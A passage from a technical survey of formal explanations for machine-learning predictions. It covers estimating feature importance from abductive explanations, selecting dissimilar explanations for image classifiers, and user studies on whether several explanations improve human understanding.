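Yu and colleagues run the enumeration loop for as long as time allows and compute FFA from the abductive explanations found so far, without trying to sample uniformly. If the loop finishes, the scores are exact, whereas random-order deletion stays biased however long it runs. In the earlier run on the car, the loop found {f3, f4}, then {f2}, then {f1}. The error after each was 2, 0.83 and 0, so the scores were exact three rounds before the loop stopped.

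The loop can search for either kind of explanation and collects the other kind along the way. Surprisingly, searching for contrastive explanations gives better early estimates of FFA. The follow-up by Yu and colleagues describes the abductive explanations found this way as guaranteed to be diverse. In general, each new one is only guaranteed to lack at least one feature of each earlier one, because it avoids a hitting set of them. For the majority neuron, the loop may find inputs 1 to 11 and then inputs 2 to 12, which share ten of their 11 members. The evidence that the explanations vary usefully comes from the experiments.

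Later, the loop mostly finds contrastive explanations, and new abductive ones become rare. Searching directly for abductive explanations then completes the list much sooner. The follow-up therefore starts with contrastive explanations and switches once. It looks at the last 50 explanations of each kind and switches when either of two conditions holds:

- average size of the abductive explanations ÷ average size of the contrastive ones ≥ α
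- |size of the newest contrastive explanation − average size of the contrastive ones| ≤ ε

The paper seems to swap the symbols when it gives their values, which should probably be α = 2 and ε = 1. The first condition is there to save computation. Shrinking a set to a small contrastive explanation takes little computation because the solver mostly has to find counterexamples, whereas shrinking one to a large abductive explanation mostly requires proving that there are none. The second condition is meant to detect when the abductive explanations already found are varied enough. Neither condition directly measures how often new abductive explanations appear. After the switch, the solver keeps everything it has learned.

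### Results on boosted trees

The 2023 paper that introduced FFA compared it with LIME and SHAP on 11 tabular datasets, using boosted trees small enough for complete enumeration. The average Manhattan distance from the exact FFA scores ranged from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME and from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, so their rankings had little in common with FFA's. Rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ranked lists are from the top down, was between 0.39 and 0.68 for both tools.

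Yu and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits and chest X-rays to 10 × 10 pixels so that they could compute exact scores. They explained 15 test images per task. Each table cell gives the error, with Kendall's tau in brackets.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | FFA after 10 s | FFA after 2 min | FFA after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 3 | 11.50 (−0.15) | 10.07 (0.48) | 5.74 (0.49) | 4.62 (0.65) | 2.67 (0.80) |
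| Digits, 1 or 7 | 12.64 (−0.33) | 8.28 (0.47) | 4.16 (0.52) | 2.50 (0.77) | 1.01 (0.89) |
| X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 17.32 (−0.02) | 17.90 (0.24) | 5.37 (0.58) | 3.39 (0.80) | 1.64 (0.92) |

After ten seconds, the digit rankings were barely closer to exact FFA than SHAP's, which took less than a second, but after 20 minutes they were much closer. For full-size images of 784 pixels, exact scores could not be computed, so the paper used its own two-hour estimates as the standard. Ten seconds of enumeration gave errors of 8 to 12, compared with 23 to 32 for SHAP and 50 to 63 for LIME. This shows that the estimates stabilize, but not that they approach the exact scores.

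The comparison with LIME and SHAP also depends on accepting FFA as the correct measure of importance, as acknowledged in the paper's conclusion. LIME and SHAP measure something else, so their distance from FFA does not necessarily mean they are wrong. The Manhattan distance is an especially unfair comparison because, unlike the rank measures, it depends on how the scores are scaled.

The follow-up tested the switching method on 75 predictions: 15 from each of the three image tasks, 15 on whether a headline is sarcastic, and 15 on whether a tweet reports a real disaster. Reaching exact scores took an average of 5.4 hours per prediction when searching only for contrastive explanations, 54 minutes when searching only for abductive ones, and 58 minutes when switching. The contrastive search had lower error than the abductive search only during the first 4% of the time taken by the slowest of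 the three methods. The abductive search found more explanations from the start, yet its early estimates were worse, which supports the claim that its explanations were less varied. Switching mostly followed whichever method was ahead. It beat both on Kullback–Leibler divergence throughout, though the paper had to replace infinite values with 0.5.

Which search direction works better depends on the problem. For finite automata, Cuartas Granada and colleagues report that the runs that finished took an average of 24.0 seconds with the contrastive search and 21.6 seconds with the abductive one. Starting the abductive search with all contrastive explanations of length one reduced its average to 19.4 seconds, but the contrastive search still did better on the hardest cases.

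None of these experiments used a neural network. Besides boosted trees and automata, the 2023 paper tested only logistic regression models that predict software defects, for which computing exact FFA took less than a second. The method also applies to neural networks because it needs only sufficiency tests, but it would be slower. In the 2019 experiments with digit networks, computing a single abductive explanation took about 53 seconds, so ten seconds of enumeration would usually produce no explanations. Yu and colleagues also leave open whether their estimates converge quickly in general.

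### Networks trained on known formulas

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) tested attribution methods on neural networks whose decision function they knew. They generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables. One family of formulas used only "and" and "or", and the other also used "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For each formula, they trained a ReLU network with six layers of 20 neurons until it made no mistakes. The networks had 12 inputs, so at least two were always irrelevant, and the test covered all 4,096 assignments.

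The ground truth was the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. A variable's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must flip before flipping that variable changes the output. For binary features, this equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains the feature. The responsibility index of Biradar and colleagues is named after the same concept but uses abductive explanations, so the two measures can differ. In the scene (1,1,0,1), both contrastive explanations have three features, and all four features have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, whereas the index gives them 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

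The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a method's scores and the ground truth, which is 0 if they have the same distribution. These are the averages for formulas with ten variables:

| Method | "And" and "or" only | With "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
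| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX, the paper's own tool, is designed to estimate degrees of responsibility, while the other methods estimate different quantities. It splits the variables into blocks, finds how many other blocks have to change before each one matters, then repeats this within the blocks. To do so, it marks variables as "unassigned", which the formulas can handle using three-valued logic. It is unclear whether B-ReX queried the trained networks or the formulas. If it queried the formulas, its lead over methods that had to work with a network means less. B-ReX also wasn't the most accurate method in every comparison. On (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ⊕ x₄), where ⊕ is "exclusive or", it identified exactly the right top features for 64% of assignments, compared with 77% for Saliency and 73% for DeepLift.

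Most of the other methods, including both based on Shapley values, did worse on the second family. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that inputs contribute separately and additively, which "exclusive or" violates. Gradient methods have a different problem. They measure how the output responds to small changes in the inputs, but the formula only fixes the output when every input is 0 or 1. So two networks that compute the same formula can get different gradient scores, although their FFA scores are identical. With only 12 binary inputs, a truth table is enough to find every abductive explanation, so researchers could add exact FFA to this test without a solver.

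## Selecting a small set of dissimilar explanations

Even when we can list every explanation of a prediction, a reader can take in only a few, and many of the explanations may be nearly the same. For example, the two abductive explanations of the scene (0,0,1,0), {f1, f2, f3} and {f1, f2, f4}, share two of their three features. The majority neuron with 21 inputs is a more extreme case. Each of its explanations has 11 inputs, and replacing any one of them with one of the other ten gives another explanation, so each explanation has 110 near-copies. Similarly, two explanations of a photograph's classification may differ only in which patch of sky they include.

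### Measuring dissimilarity

The simplest measure for two explanations A and B is the size of their overlap, |A ∩ B|, which is the number of features they share. The Jaccard distance also takes their lengths into account:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that share nothing. The two explanations above contain four distinct features in total and share two of them, so their distance is 1/2. The scene (1,1,0,1) has the explanations {f1}, {f2} and {f3, f4}, which are all at distance 1 from each other.

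The two measures can disagree when explanations differ in length. Two explanations that have two features each and share one have a Jaccard distance of 0.67. If they have 20 features each and share one, the distance is 0.97, though the overlap is 1 in both cases. Selecting by overlap alone therefore favours short explanations, because they have few features to share.

A complete assignment gives a value to every variable, so we compare the values instead. The Hamming distance is the number of variables on which two assignments differ. Unlike the count of distinct assignments that Verreet and colleagues use, it separates near-copies from assignments with little in common.

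None of these measures accounts for what the features mean. If two neighbouring patches each show part of a bird's beak and each is enough for the label, the two explanations share no features and so have the maximum Jaccard distance, but a person would probably say that both are "the beak".

### Spreading out or covering

Suppose a prediction has five explanations and we can show two:

{1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,5,6}, {1,5,7}, {8,9,10}

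One aim is to spread the selection out by minimizing the largest overlap between any two selected explanations. The first four candidates all contain feature 1, so we have to show {8,9,10} and one of the others. Another aim is to cover the list by representing as many candidates as possible. Suppose an explanation represents itself and any other that shares at least two features with it. Then {1,2,3} and {1,5,6} represent every candidate except {8,9,10}, which is four of the five, while {1,2,3} and {8,9,10} represent only three.

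Shitole and colleagues prefer to select dissimilar explanations because, when a list is repetitive, a selection can represent most of it and still be repetitive. But their approach gives an isolated explanation as much space as one with a hundred variants. A reader who sees only {1,2,3} and {8,9,10} can't tell that feature 1 occurs in four of the five explanations.

### Beam search and greedy selection

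Shitole and colleagues first search for masked-input explanations that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. A 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ combinations of patches, or about 560 trillion, so the search can try only a small fraction of them. The 2020 version of the paper used a heatmap to pick the 20 most promising patches and tried combinations of up to three, of which there are 1,350. The revised version uses beam search, which builds regions patch by patch and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. The beam width is the number of regions kept. Finding one image's explanations took 11 seconds on average with a width of 3 and 28 seconds with a width of 15.

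The coarse grid saves time. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022), which reuses the method, notes that large patches also help to avoid adversarial masks, which are patterns that change the network's output but have no meaningful content.

The search usually returns many similar regions, so a greedy algorithm selects three. At each step, it adds the candidate whose largest overlap with any explanation already selected is smallest. Here is a run on the candidates {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {5,6}:

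| Step | Already selected | Largest overlap of each remaining candidate | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 for all four | {1,2}, after a tie |
| 2 | {1,2} | 1 for {1,3} and {1,4}, 0 for {5,6} | {5,6} |
| 3 | {1,2}, {5,6} | 1 for {1,3} and {1,4} | {1,3}, after a tie |

The largest overlap in the result is 1, which is the lowest possible because at least two of any three candidates here contain feature 1. But the third explanation adds little, because the list contains only two really different explanations and the algorithm, which must return three, has to include a near-copy.

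The algorithm does not always find the best selection. For example, the best two of {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,4} are {1,3} and {2,4}, which share nothing. If the algorithm starts with {1,2}, its second choice will overlap with the first.

Shitole and colleagues mention a provable approximation factor but do not state it. We can derive one for distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, such as the Jaccard distance, where a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. If the greedy algorithm always adds the candidate farthest from its nearest selected neighbour, the smallest distance between any two explanations it selects is at least half of the best possible.

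To see why, let D be the smallest distance between any two members of the best selection of k explanations. As long as the algorithm has selected fewer than k explanations, some candidate is at least D/2 away from every selected one. Otherwise, each of the k members of the best selection would be closer than D/2 to a selected explanation, and two of them would share the same one. By the triangle inequality, those two would be less than D apart, which contradicts the definition of D.

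The argument also works for overlap if all candidates have the same length, because a smaller overlap then means that more features differ. For example, if every candidate has ten patches and some three candidates share no patches with each other, the greedy algorithm will select three candidates of which any two share at most five patches. The argument doesn't apply when lengths differ, as they can for regions from the beam search. Suppose the candidates are {1,…,10}, {1,…,5,11} and {6,…,10,12}. If the algorithm selects two and starts with the longest, the second shares five of its six features with the first, while the two shorter candidates share nothing. A simple remedy is to repeat the selection from each starting candidate and keep the best result.

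### How many dissimilar explanations images have

Shitole and colleagues applied the search to VGGNet and images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They report an average of about two explanations per image if no two may share a patch, and about five if any two may share one patch. However, a second table in the paper lists 79% of images as having only one explanation under the first rule, and 59% under the second.

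These figures can't all be right. For a beam width of 15, the paper's appendix gives the exact average number of explanations as 1.87, with a variance of 1.01, and as 4.51, with a variance of 7.22, when the images share a patch. If 79% of the images had one explanation and the average were 1.87, the other 21% would average 5.1, and the variance would be at least 2.8. With a shared patch, if 59% had one explanation, the other 41% would average 9.6, and the variance would be at least 17.7. The appendix also gives two and three as the most common numbers of explanations, which is impossible if most images have only one. The averages for a beam width of 3 don't fit the percentages either.

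The abstract of the version Shitole and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 says only that "many images" have several explanations, which doesn't settle the matter. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary by the same research group, reports that about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet images had more than one explanation when two explanations could share a patch, which is closer to the percentages. This figure probably comes from the same data as the earlier table, where the shares of images with two to five explanations add up to 31%, so it isn't independent confirmation.

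Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) provide better evidence in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They ran Shitole and colleagues' software on 3,923 ImageNet images with another network, ResNet50, and allowed no overlap between explanations. The software found only one explanation for 2,757 of the images (70%), and an average of about 1.5 per image.

This search probably finds two or more explanations that share no patches for between a fifth and a third of ImageNet images. The averages of two and five are not reliable enough to use. All of these numbers depend on the grid, the mask, the threshold and the search, which can miss explanations.

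For about 80% of the images, the search found an explanation that covers at most 20% of the image, or nine patches. This result doesn't depend on the disputed counts. It means that VGGNet is often nearly as confident with a small part of an image as with the whole.

### Extracting explanations from a ranking of pixels

Chockler and colleagues built their own tool, MULTEX, which doesn't need a grid. It works in four stages:

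1. **Rank the pixels.** MULTEX divides the image into a few large random regions, masks combinations of them, and estimates how responsible each region is for the label. It then divides the responsible regions further. Repeating this with different starting regions and combining the results gives every pixel a score.
2. **Search with a spotlight.** It places a circle at a random position and masks everything outside. If the network still gives the original label, the circle contains an explanation. If not, MULTEX enlarges the circle several times, then moves it towards pixels with higher scores.
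3. **Shrink.** Starting from a fully masked image, it adds the pixels inside the circle from the highest score to the lowest, until the label returns.
4. **Separate.** It looks for the largest group of explanations in which no two overlap by more than a chosen limit.

In the last stage, MULTEX measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no elements. For example, it is 1/2 for {1,2} and {1,3}. If two groups are equally large, MULTEX chooses the one with the smaller total area.

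Chockler and colleagues prove that finding a given number of explanations within an overlap limit is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding an independent set in a graph whose edges join explanations that overlap too much. This matters little for short lists, because a computer can check every subset. MULTEX searches for ten explanations by default, which have only 1,024 subsets.

The explanations in MULTEX are approximate because they aren't always minimal. The third stage stops as soon as the label returns, even though a pixel it added early may no longer be necessary.

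#### The criticism of the earlier method

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of explanations can grow exponentially, using an example that works like the majority neuron. They also object that the earlier method can produce thousands of explanations for one image, which they consider implausible for a photograph of a dog, but their own proof makes this part of the objection weak. Thousands of overlapping explanations may be variants of a few, which is why Shitole and colleagues select three.

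They are right, however, that the definition can accept a region for which the network ranks another label first. MULTEX requires the original label to rank first. When they reran the earlier software with its usual 90% threshold, the original label ranked first in 94% of the ImageNet cases. With a 1% threshold, it ranked first in 2%, so the results at that setting explain almost nothing. But Shitole and colleagues never proposed such a low threshold.

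#### The comparison

To make the comparison fairer, Chockler and colleagues also ran MULTEX with a 90% confidence threshold. They used ResNet50 and did not allow explanations to overlap. The table shows the share of images for which each method found more than one explanation:

| Image collection | Images | Beam search, 90% threshold | MULTEX, 90% threshold | MULTEX, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
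| ImageNet | 3,923 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| Pascal VOC | 1,449 | 21% | 36% | 80% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 27% | 45% | 84% |

MULTEX found a second explanation more often than the beam search did, but the paper's claim that it consistently finds more is too strong. The beam search found five or more explanations for 84 ImageNet images, compared with 31 for MULTEX with the threshold. MULTEX's explanations were also smaller, covering about 8% of the image compared with 14%. Their smaller size may partly account for MULTEX's higher counts, because more small regions fit into an image without overlapping. MULTEX took about 15 seconds per image, compared with 10 for the beam search.

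The confidence requirement, shown in the last column, affects the number of explanations far more than the choice of tool does. Nearly all ImageNet images have several explanations when a region only has to produce the right label, at any confidence, but about half do with the 90% threshold. A count of an image's explanations therefore means little unless the confidence requirement is also given.

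The definition may affect which networks appear similar. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) use the beam search to compare network designs. They call a network compositional if it bases its decision on many patches together, so that removing a few only lowers its confidence, and disjunctive if any one of several separate small regions is enough for the decision. They group ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with transformers as compositional, and classify older convolutional networks as disjunctive. Using MULTEX, however, Chockler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt resembled the older ResNet50 and that a transformer differed from both.

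### Searching for dissimilar satisfying assignments

Another approach is to aim for dissimilarity during the search, instead of collecting many candidates and discarding most of them. Liang, Zhou and Yin (2025) do this in *DiverSAT* for complete assignments that satisfy a formula. They note that current SAT solvers tend to return the same or similar assignments when run repeatedly, and that uniform samplers don't directly consider dissimilarity. They try to find k satisfying assignments with the largest possible sum of Hamming distances over all pairs.

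DiverSAT begins with k satisfying assignments and tries to replace them with more dissimilar ones. When it constructs a new assignment, it usually favours values that are rare in the current set. For example, if the variable for a red light is 1 in seven of ten assignments, DiverSAT sets it to 1 with probability 0.3 if the value isn't forced. The result may violate some clauses, so a local search flips variables one at a time until the formula is true. The new assignment replaces the worst current one if it is farther from the others on average. When the set stops improving, DiverSAT instead compares the new assignment with its nearest neighbour, which helps the search progress again.

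Liang and colleagues compared DiverSAT with an earlier algorithm and a solver that makes random choices, using sets of 10, 50 and 100 assignments on 17 kinds of problem. DiverSAT had the highest average total for every kind of problem and set size, but usually took longer. For 100 assignments on hardware-checking problems, its total was 28% higher than the earlier algorithm's, but it took 17 minutes instead of 7. Liang and colleagues wrote their own version of the earlier algorithm because its code was not available, so the original might perform differently.

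For some of these problems, we can calculate how close DiverSAT comes to the maximum. In the "flat" problems, the task is to colour a graph with three colours, using one variable for each combination of vertex and colour. If two colourings give a vertex different colours, they differ in two variables there. Among ten colourings, at most 33 of the 45 pairs can differ at a given vertex, which happens when four colourings use one colour there and three use each of the others. With 30 vertices, the total is at most 33 × 2 × 30 = 1,980. DiverSAT averaged 1,978, the earlier algorithm 1,877 and the random solver 1,832.

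But solutions can have a high total without differing in a way that matters. If we take one colouring and change red to green, green to blue and blue to red, every vertex changes colour, though the graph is still divided into the same three groups.

The sum can also hide near-copies. Consider two selections of four scenes in which the car brakes:

- (0,1,1,0), (0,1,1,1), (1,0,0,0), (1,0,0,1)
- (0,1,1,0), (0,1,0,1), (1,0,1,0), (1,0,0,1)

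Both selections have a total distance of 16, the maximum for four variables. In the first, two pairs of scenes differ only in whether there is a crosswalk. In the second, any two scenes differ in at least two features. Maximizing the smallest distance therefore favors the second selection, while maximizing the total distance favors neither.

DiverSAT could in principle also search for dissimilar abductive explanations. It could take as input the formula from the previous section whose satisfying assignments correspond to the abductive explanations. The Hamming distance between two assignments would then be the number of features that occur in only one of the two explanations. However, Liang and colleagues did not test such formulas, and writing this one requires listing every contrastive explanation.

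### From single images to named parts

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) uses many explanations per image to describe how a network recognizes a whole class, such as a species of bird. People first label parts such as "head" and "wing" on a small share of the images. For every other image, a program finds a similar labelled one, matches the two using the network's internal signals, and copies the part names over. A beam search then finds explanations made of superpixels, and replacing the superpixels with their part names gives short lists such as {head, wing}.

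Rathore and Tadepalli combine these lists with a greedy covering algorithm, which at each step picks the list that explains the most images not yet covered. Suppose {head, wing} explains six images, {head, beak} explains five, four of them among those six, and {tail, chest} explains three others. The algorithm picks {head, wing} first and then {tail, chest}, which adds three images while {head, beak} would add only one.

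They tested the rules on images they had not used to build them, and measured how many of these images the rules covered. Rules with high coverage may not distinguish one class from another, and Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation might hold for several classes. Some of the part names are also wrong. On a dataset with 158 classes, the program labelled 84% of the superpixels correctly on average. If errors were independent, all three names in an explanation of three superpixels would be right only about 60% of the time.

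### What selection can hide

Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". MULTEX found three explanations for the label. Two contain part of the racket. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident on it (0.25 compared with about 0.23). A user who saw only one of the first two would have no reason to doubt the network. The third explanation is a good reason to investigate, although it doesn't prove that the network relied on the shorts in the full photograph, because the rest of the image was masked during the test.

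Whether a user sees the shorts depends on the selection method. Covering would probably drop them if most of the other candidates contained the racket. Spreading out favours them, but only if the search found them, and a search guided by a heatmap may never try regions marked as unimportant. All three explanations would also fail a 90% confidence threshold if the network's confidence in the full photograph was above about 0.28.

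A small region of an image can reveal a serious error in a network. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. For some patients, a printed character in the corner of the image was enough for a positive result. A detailed heatmap showed this problem, while a coarser one highlighted only the chest. When the researchers removed the characters from the data, the network performed much better on new images. A selection method that favours typical explanations might leave out the corner because the corner is unrelated to the chest.

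People can also remove such evidence on purpose. Rathore and Tadepalli tested a second kind of rule, which describes how parts are arranged, such as "head above body". They left out all relations involving the background because they considered them uninformative, although this lowered the coverage. But if a network recognizes a bird by the branch it sits on, users need to see the background.

The choice of measure also affects which explanations are selected. With grid patches as features, two explanations that cover different halves of a tennis racket count as completely different and could take two of three places. With named parts, both would be "racket", which would leave a place for the shorts.

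## Whether several explanations improve human understanding

Selecting dissimilar explanations is only worthwhile if people learn more from several explanations than from one. Shitole and colleagues and Chockler and colleagues each make part of the case that they do. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone who sees one sufficient set of features tends to assume that the prediction needs those features.
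2. Another explanation shows which other features would have forced the same prediction.
3. Knowing the alternatives, the person can better predict what the model will do when the input changes.
4. The person is also more likely to notice when the model relies on something irrelevant.

### One explanation mistaken for the rule

In the scene (1,1,0,1), a passenger who hears only "red light" may wrongly expect the car to drive on at green. Suppose the passenger treats the explanations they hear as the whole rule and expects braking only when at least one of them holds. We can then measure the effect of this misreading by counting the wrong predictions over all 16 scenes.

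| Explanations the passenger hears | Scenes in which the passenger expects braking | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| {f3, f4} | 4 | 9 |
| {f2} | 8 | 5 |
| {f2} and {f3, f4} | 10 | 3 |
| {f1} and {f2} | 12 | 1 |
| all three | 13 | 0 |

More explanations reduce errors here, but the number corrected depends on which explanation comes next. After "red light", hearing "pedestrian" corrects four of the five errors, while hearing about the speed and the crosswalk corrects two.

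The explanation {f2} is correct, so these errors come from how the passenger reads it. A more careful passenger would conclude only that the car brakes at every red light, and would make no prediction for the other eight scenes. This passenger is never wrong, and further explanations only let them predict more scenes. How much a second explanation helps therefore depends on how people read the first, which is a psychological question.

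The last row of the table also makes the argument look stronger than it is. All three parts of the braking rule are true in (1,1,0,1), so the explanations of this scene happen to cover the whole rule. In (0,1,1,0), the only explanation is {f2}, and a passenger who treats this complete list as the rule still makes five wrong predictions. A passenger who knows the list is complete can infer that the car would not brake if only the light changed, but not what it would do if it were also speeding near a crosswalk.

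The same argument favours dissimilar explanations over similar ones. Suppose a reader sees two explanations of the majority neuron with 21 inputs, inputs 1 to 11 and inputs 2 to 12. The reader may well think that the output needs the ten inputs they share, although none of them is necessary. With inputs 1 to 11 and inputs 11 to 21, the reader could suspect only input 11 of being necessary. If two abductive explanations share no features, then no feature is necessary, because a necessary feature would be in both.

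Image classifiers can behave in the same way. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a photograph of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognize the bus, yet the network stayed confident when that patch was removed. Someone who saw only the patch could easily think that the network needed it. The researchers noticed this behavior while working on a tool that marks the important parts of an image, and it led them to search for several explanations per image.

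Showing several explanations may help partly because it raises the chance of including one that reveals a fault. Suppose one of an image's ten explanations reveals a fault, such as ResNet50 labelling the tennis player's shorts "racket". A user shown one explanation at random has a 10% chance of seeing that explanation, and a user shown three has a 30% chance. Choosing dissimilar explanations may improve these odds if it is unlike the rest. But the user still has to recognize the fault, and two sensible explanations beside it might make it easier to dismiss.

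### What people want from an explanation

People explain things to each other without listing every sufficient set. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain everyday events. He concludes that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the selection.

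This finding counts against showing complete lists, such as the 30 explanations for the predicted party of one Republican. It counts less against showing two or three short explanations. But each of those 30 fixes at least nine votes, so even one of them includes many more causes than people usually select.

The explanation people expect can differ from the one that helps them. A passenger may be satisfied with "red light" as the reason a car stopped and still wrongly predict what it will do at green. Miller's review gives a reason to doubt that people will read extra explanations, but it doesn't refute the claim that several explanations improve people's predictions.

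Two of his other findings suggest ways to say less. People fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. For a passenger who has seen the pedestrian but not the traffic light, "red light" is more useful than "pedestrian", and no measure of overlap between explanations can capture this difference. People also ask why one thing happened instead of another. If a passenger asks why the car braked instead of driving on, a contrastive explanation is a direct answer: the car would not have braked if there had been no pedestrian, the light had not been red, and the car had been driving slowly. All three changes are necessary in this explanation, so the passenger also learns that a green light alone would not have been enough.

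Longer explanations also take more effort to read. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) with 100 participants. People responded more slowly and were less satisfied when an explanation was larger, repeated variables, or contained more separate ideas.

The effect of repetition is another reason to avoid similar explanations. When explanations have to overlap, as the two for the scene (0,0,1,0) do, we can merge them into one sentence: "no pedestrian, no red light, and either a low speed or no crosswalk".

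A more serious risk is that explanations make wrong predictions more convincing. According to the same survey, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied over 1,500 people and found that those who saw an explanation for each of the AI's recommendations were more likely to accept them, even when they were incorrect. The explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Seeing three explanations instead of one might make people even more likely to accept a wrong prediction, unless one of the three looks suspicious.

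### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues tested whether showing users several explanations helps them. Their display, called a structured attention graph, starts with the three dissimilar regions that their algorithm selects. Below each region, the graph shows what happens when parts of it are removed.

For a region with patches a, b and c, the program deletes one patch at a time, which gives {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. It runs the network on each of these and displays the confidence next to the image, with a red outline around the deleted patch. It then deletes another patch from each image, but stops wherever the confidence has fallen below 40%, to keep the graph uncluttered. A region of three patches produces up to seven images, counting the region itself, so a graph with three such regions has up to 21. Shitole and colleagues chose three regions to balance variety against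 the risk of overwhelming the user.

A large drop in confidence means that the deleted patch was important in that region. In one example, VGGNet mislabelled a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart" because a fence on the coast looked like one. The network's confidence was over 83% with the fence and its reflection visible, but 52% with only the fence. The network had therefore used the reflection as further evidence, although the reflection was not enough on its own. This finding only requires comparing one region with a part of itself, so the example supports showing smaller versions of a region rather than several regions.

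### The user study

For the main experiment, Shitole and colleagues recruited 60 engineering students aged 18 to 30 and randomly divided them into three groups. One group worked with the graph, and the other two with heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its importance, from the tools I-GOS and Grad-CAM.

After a tutorial, each participant answered ten questions about images from ten ImageNet classes. For each question, participants saw a photograph, the network's label for it, and two copies of the photograph with different regions blurred. They had to choose the copy that the network was more likely to give the same label. They answered each question first without an explanation, then again with a heatmap or a graph. They also rated how sure they were, from 0 to 100.

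The graph never contained the two blurred copies, but participants who had the graph could click on a copy to highlight the images in the graph that shared patches with it.

| Explanation | Average score out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The graph's lead over each heatmap was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Guessing would give an average score of 5, so the heatmaps were almost useless for this task. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives the average accuracy without an explanation as 57%, slightly higher than with either heatmap, and suggests that the heatmaps may have misled people into focusing on a single explanation. However, this difference in accuracy was not significant, so it is hardly evidence that one explanation misleads.

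People who used the graph were also better at judging their own answers, as they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas people with heatmaps were about equally confident either way. However, there is little data on the graph users' wrong answers. If the groups were equal in size, 20 people used the graph and gave only about 28 wrong answers, compared with more than 90 in each of the other groups.

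Participants spent about 70% longer on a question with the graph than with a heatmap, while heatmaps took no longer than having no explanation. Shitole and colleagues argue that the better understanding justifies the extra time. That seems reasonable for an engineer looking for a fault, but less so for someone who has to check hundreds of predictions a day.

#### Removing parts of the display

Shitole and colleagues then recruited 40 more students to find out which parts of the display mattered. One group saw the graph without the highlighting, and the other saw the three regions and the highlighting, but not the smaller versions below them.

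| Display | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Regions, smaller versions and highlighting | 8.6 | about 70% more than with heatmaps |
| No highlighting | significantly lower | longer than the full display |
| No smaller versions | significantly lower | shorter than the full display |

The paper shows the average scores of the two reduced displays only in plots. In both groups, participants were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

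The highlighting made a large difference. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, an earlier version of the graph did not improve people's answers, even though they took 140% more time than without an explanation. They spent much of that time comparing the patches in the question with those in the graph. When the researchers added interactive arrows that point to similar images, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose from 66% to 86%.

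A better interface thus accounted for 20 of the 29 percentage points gained over having no explanation. Several correct explanations can still be of little help if people find them hard to compare with the case in question.

### What the graph study can show

The result can't be attributed to the number of explanations, because the graph differed from the heatmaps in several ways, any of which could have helped. The graph had three regions instead of one map, and each region was presented as enough for the label, whereas a heatmap only ranks parts of the image by importance. The graph also gave the network's confidence for many partly hidden images and came with the highlighting.

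The study could not test whether several explanations are better than one, because no group saw a single region with its smaller versions and the same highlighting. It also had no group that saw three near-copies, which it needed to test whether dissimilar explanations are better than similar ones.

The group that saw only the three regions provides the closest test of selecting dissimilar explanations, because the selection algorithm returns exactly these regions. These participants scored significantly lower than those with the full graph, so at least part of the benefit came from the smaller versions and their confidence values. The regions may still have helped, since all scores of 8 or more came from people who used the full graph or one of its reduced versions, not heatmaps. But the reported significance tests compare the reduced displays only with the full graph, so it is unclear how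 far the regions alone outperform a heatmap. The two extra groups were also added after the main experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the full or reduced graphs.

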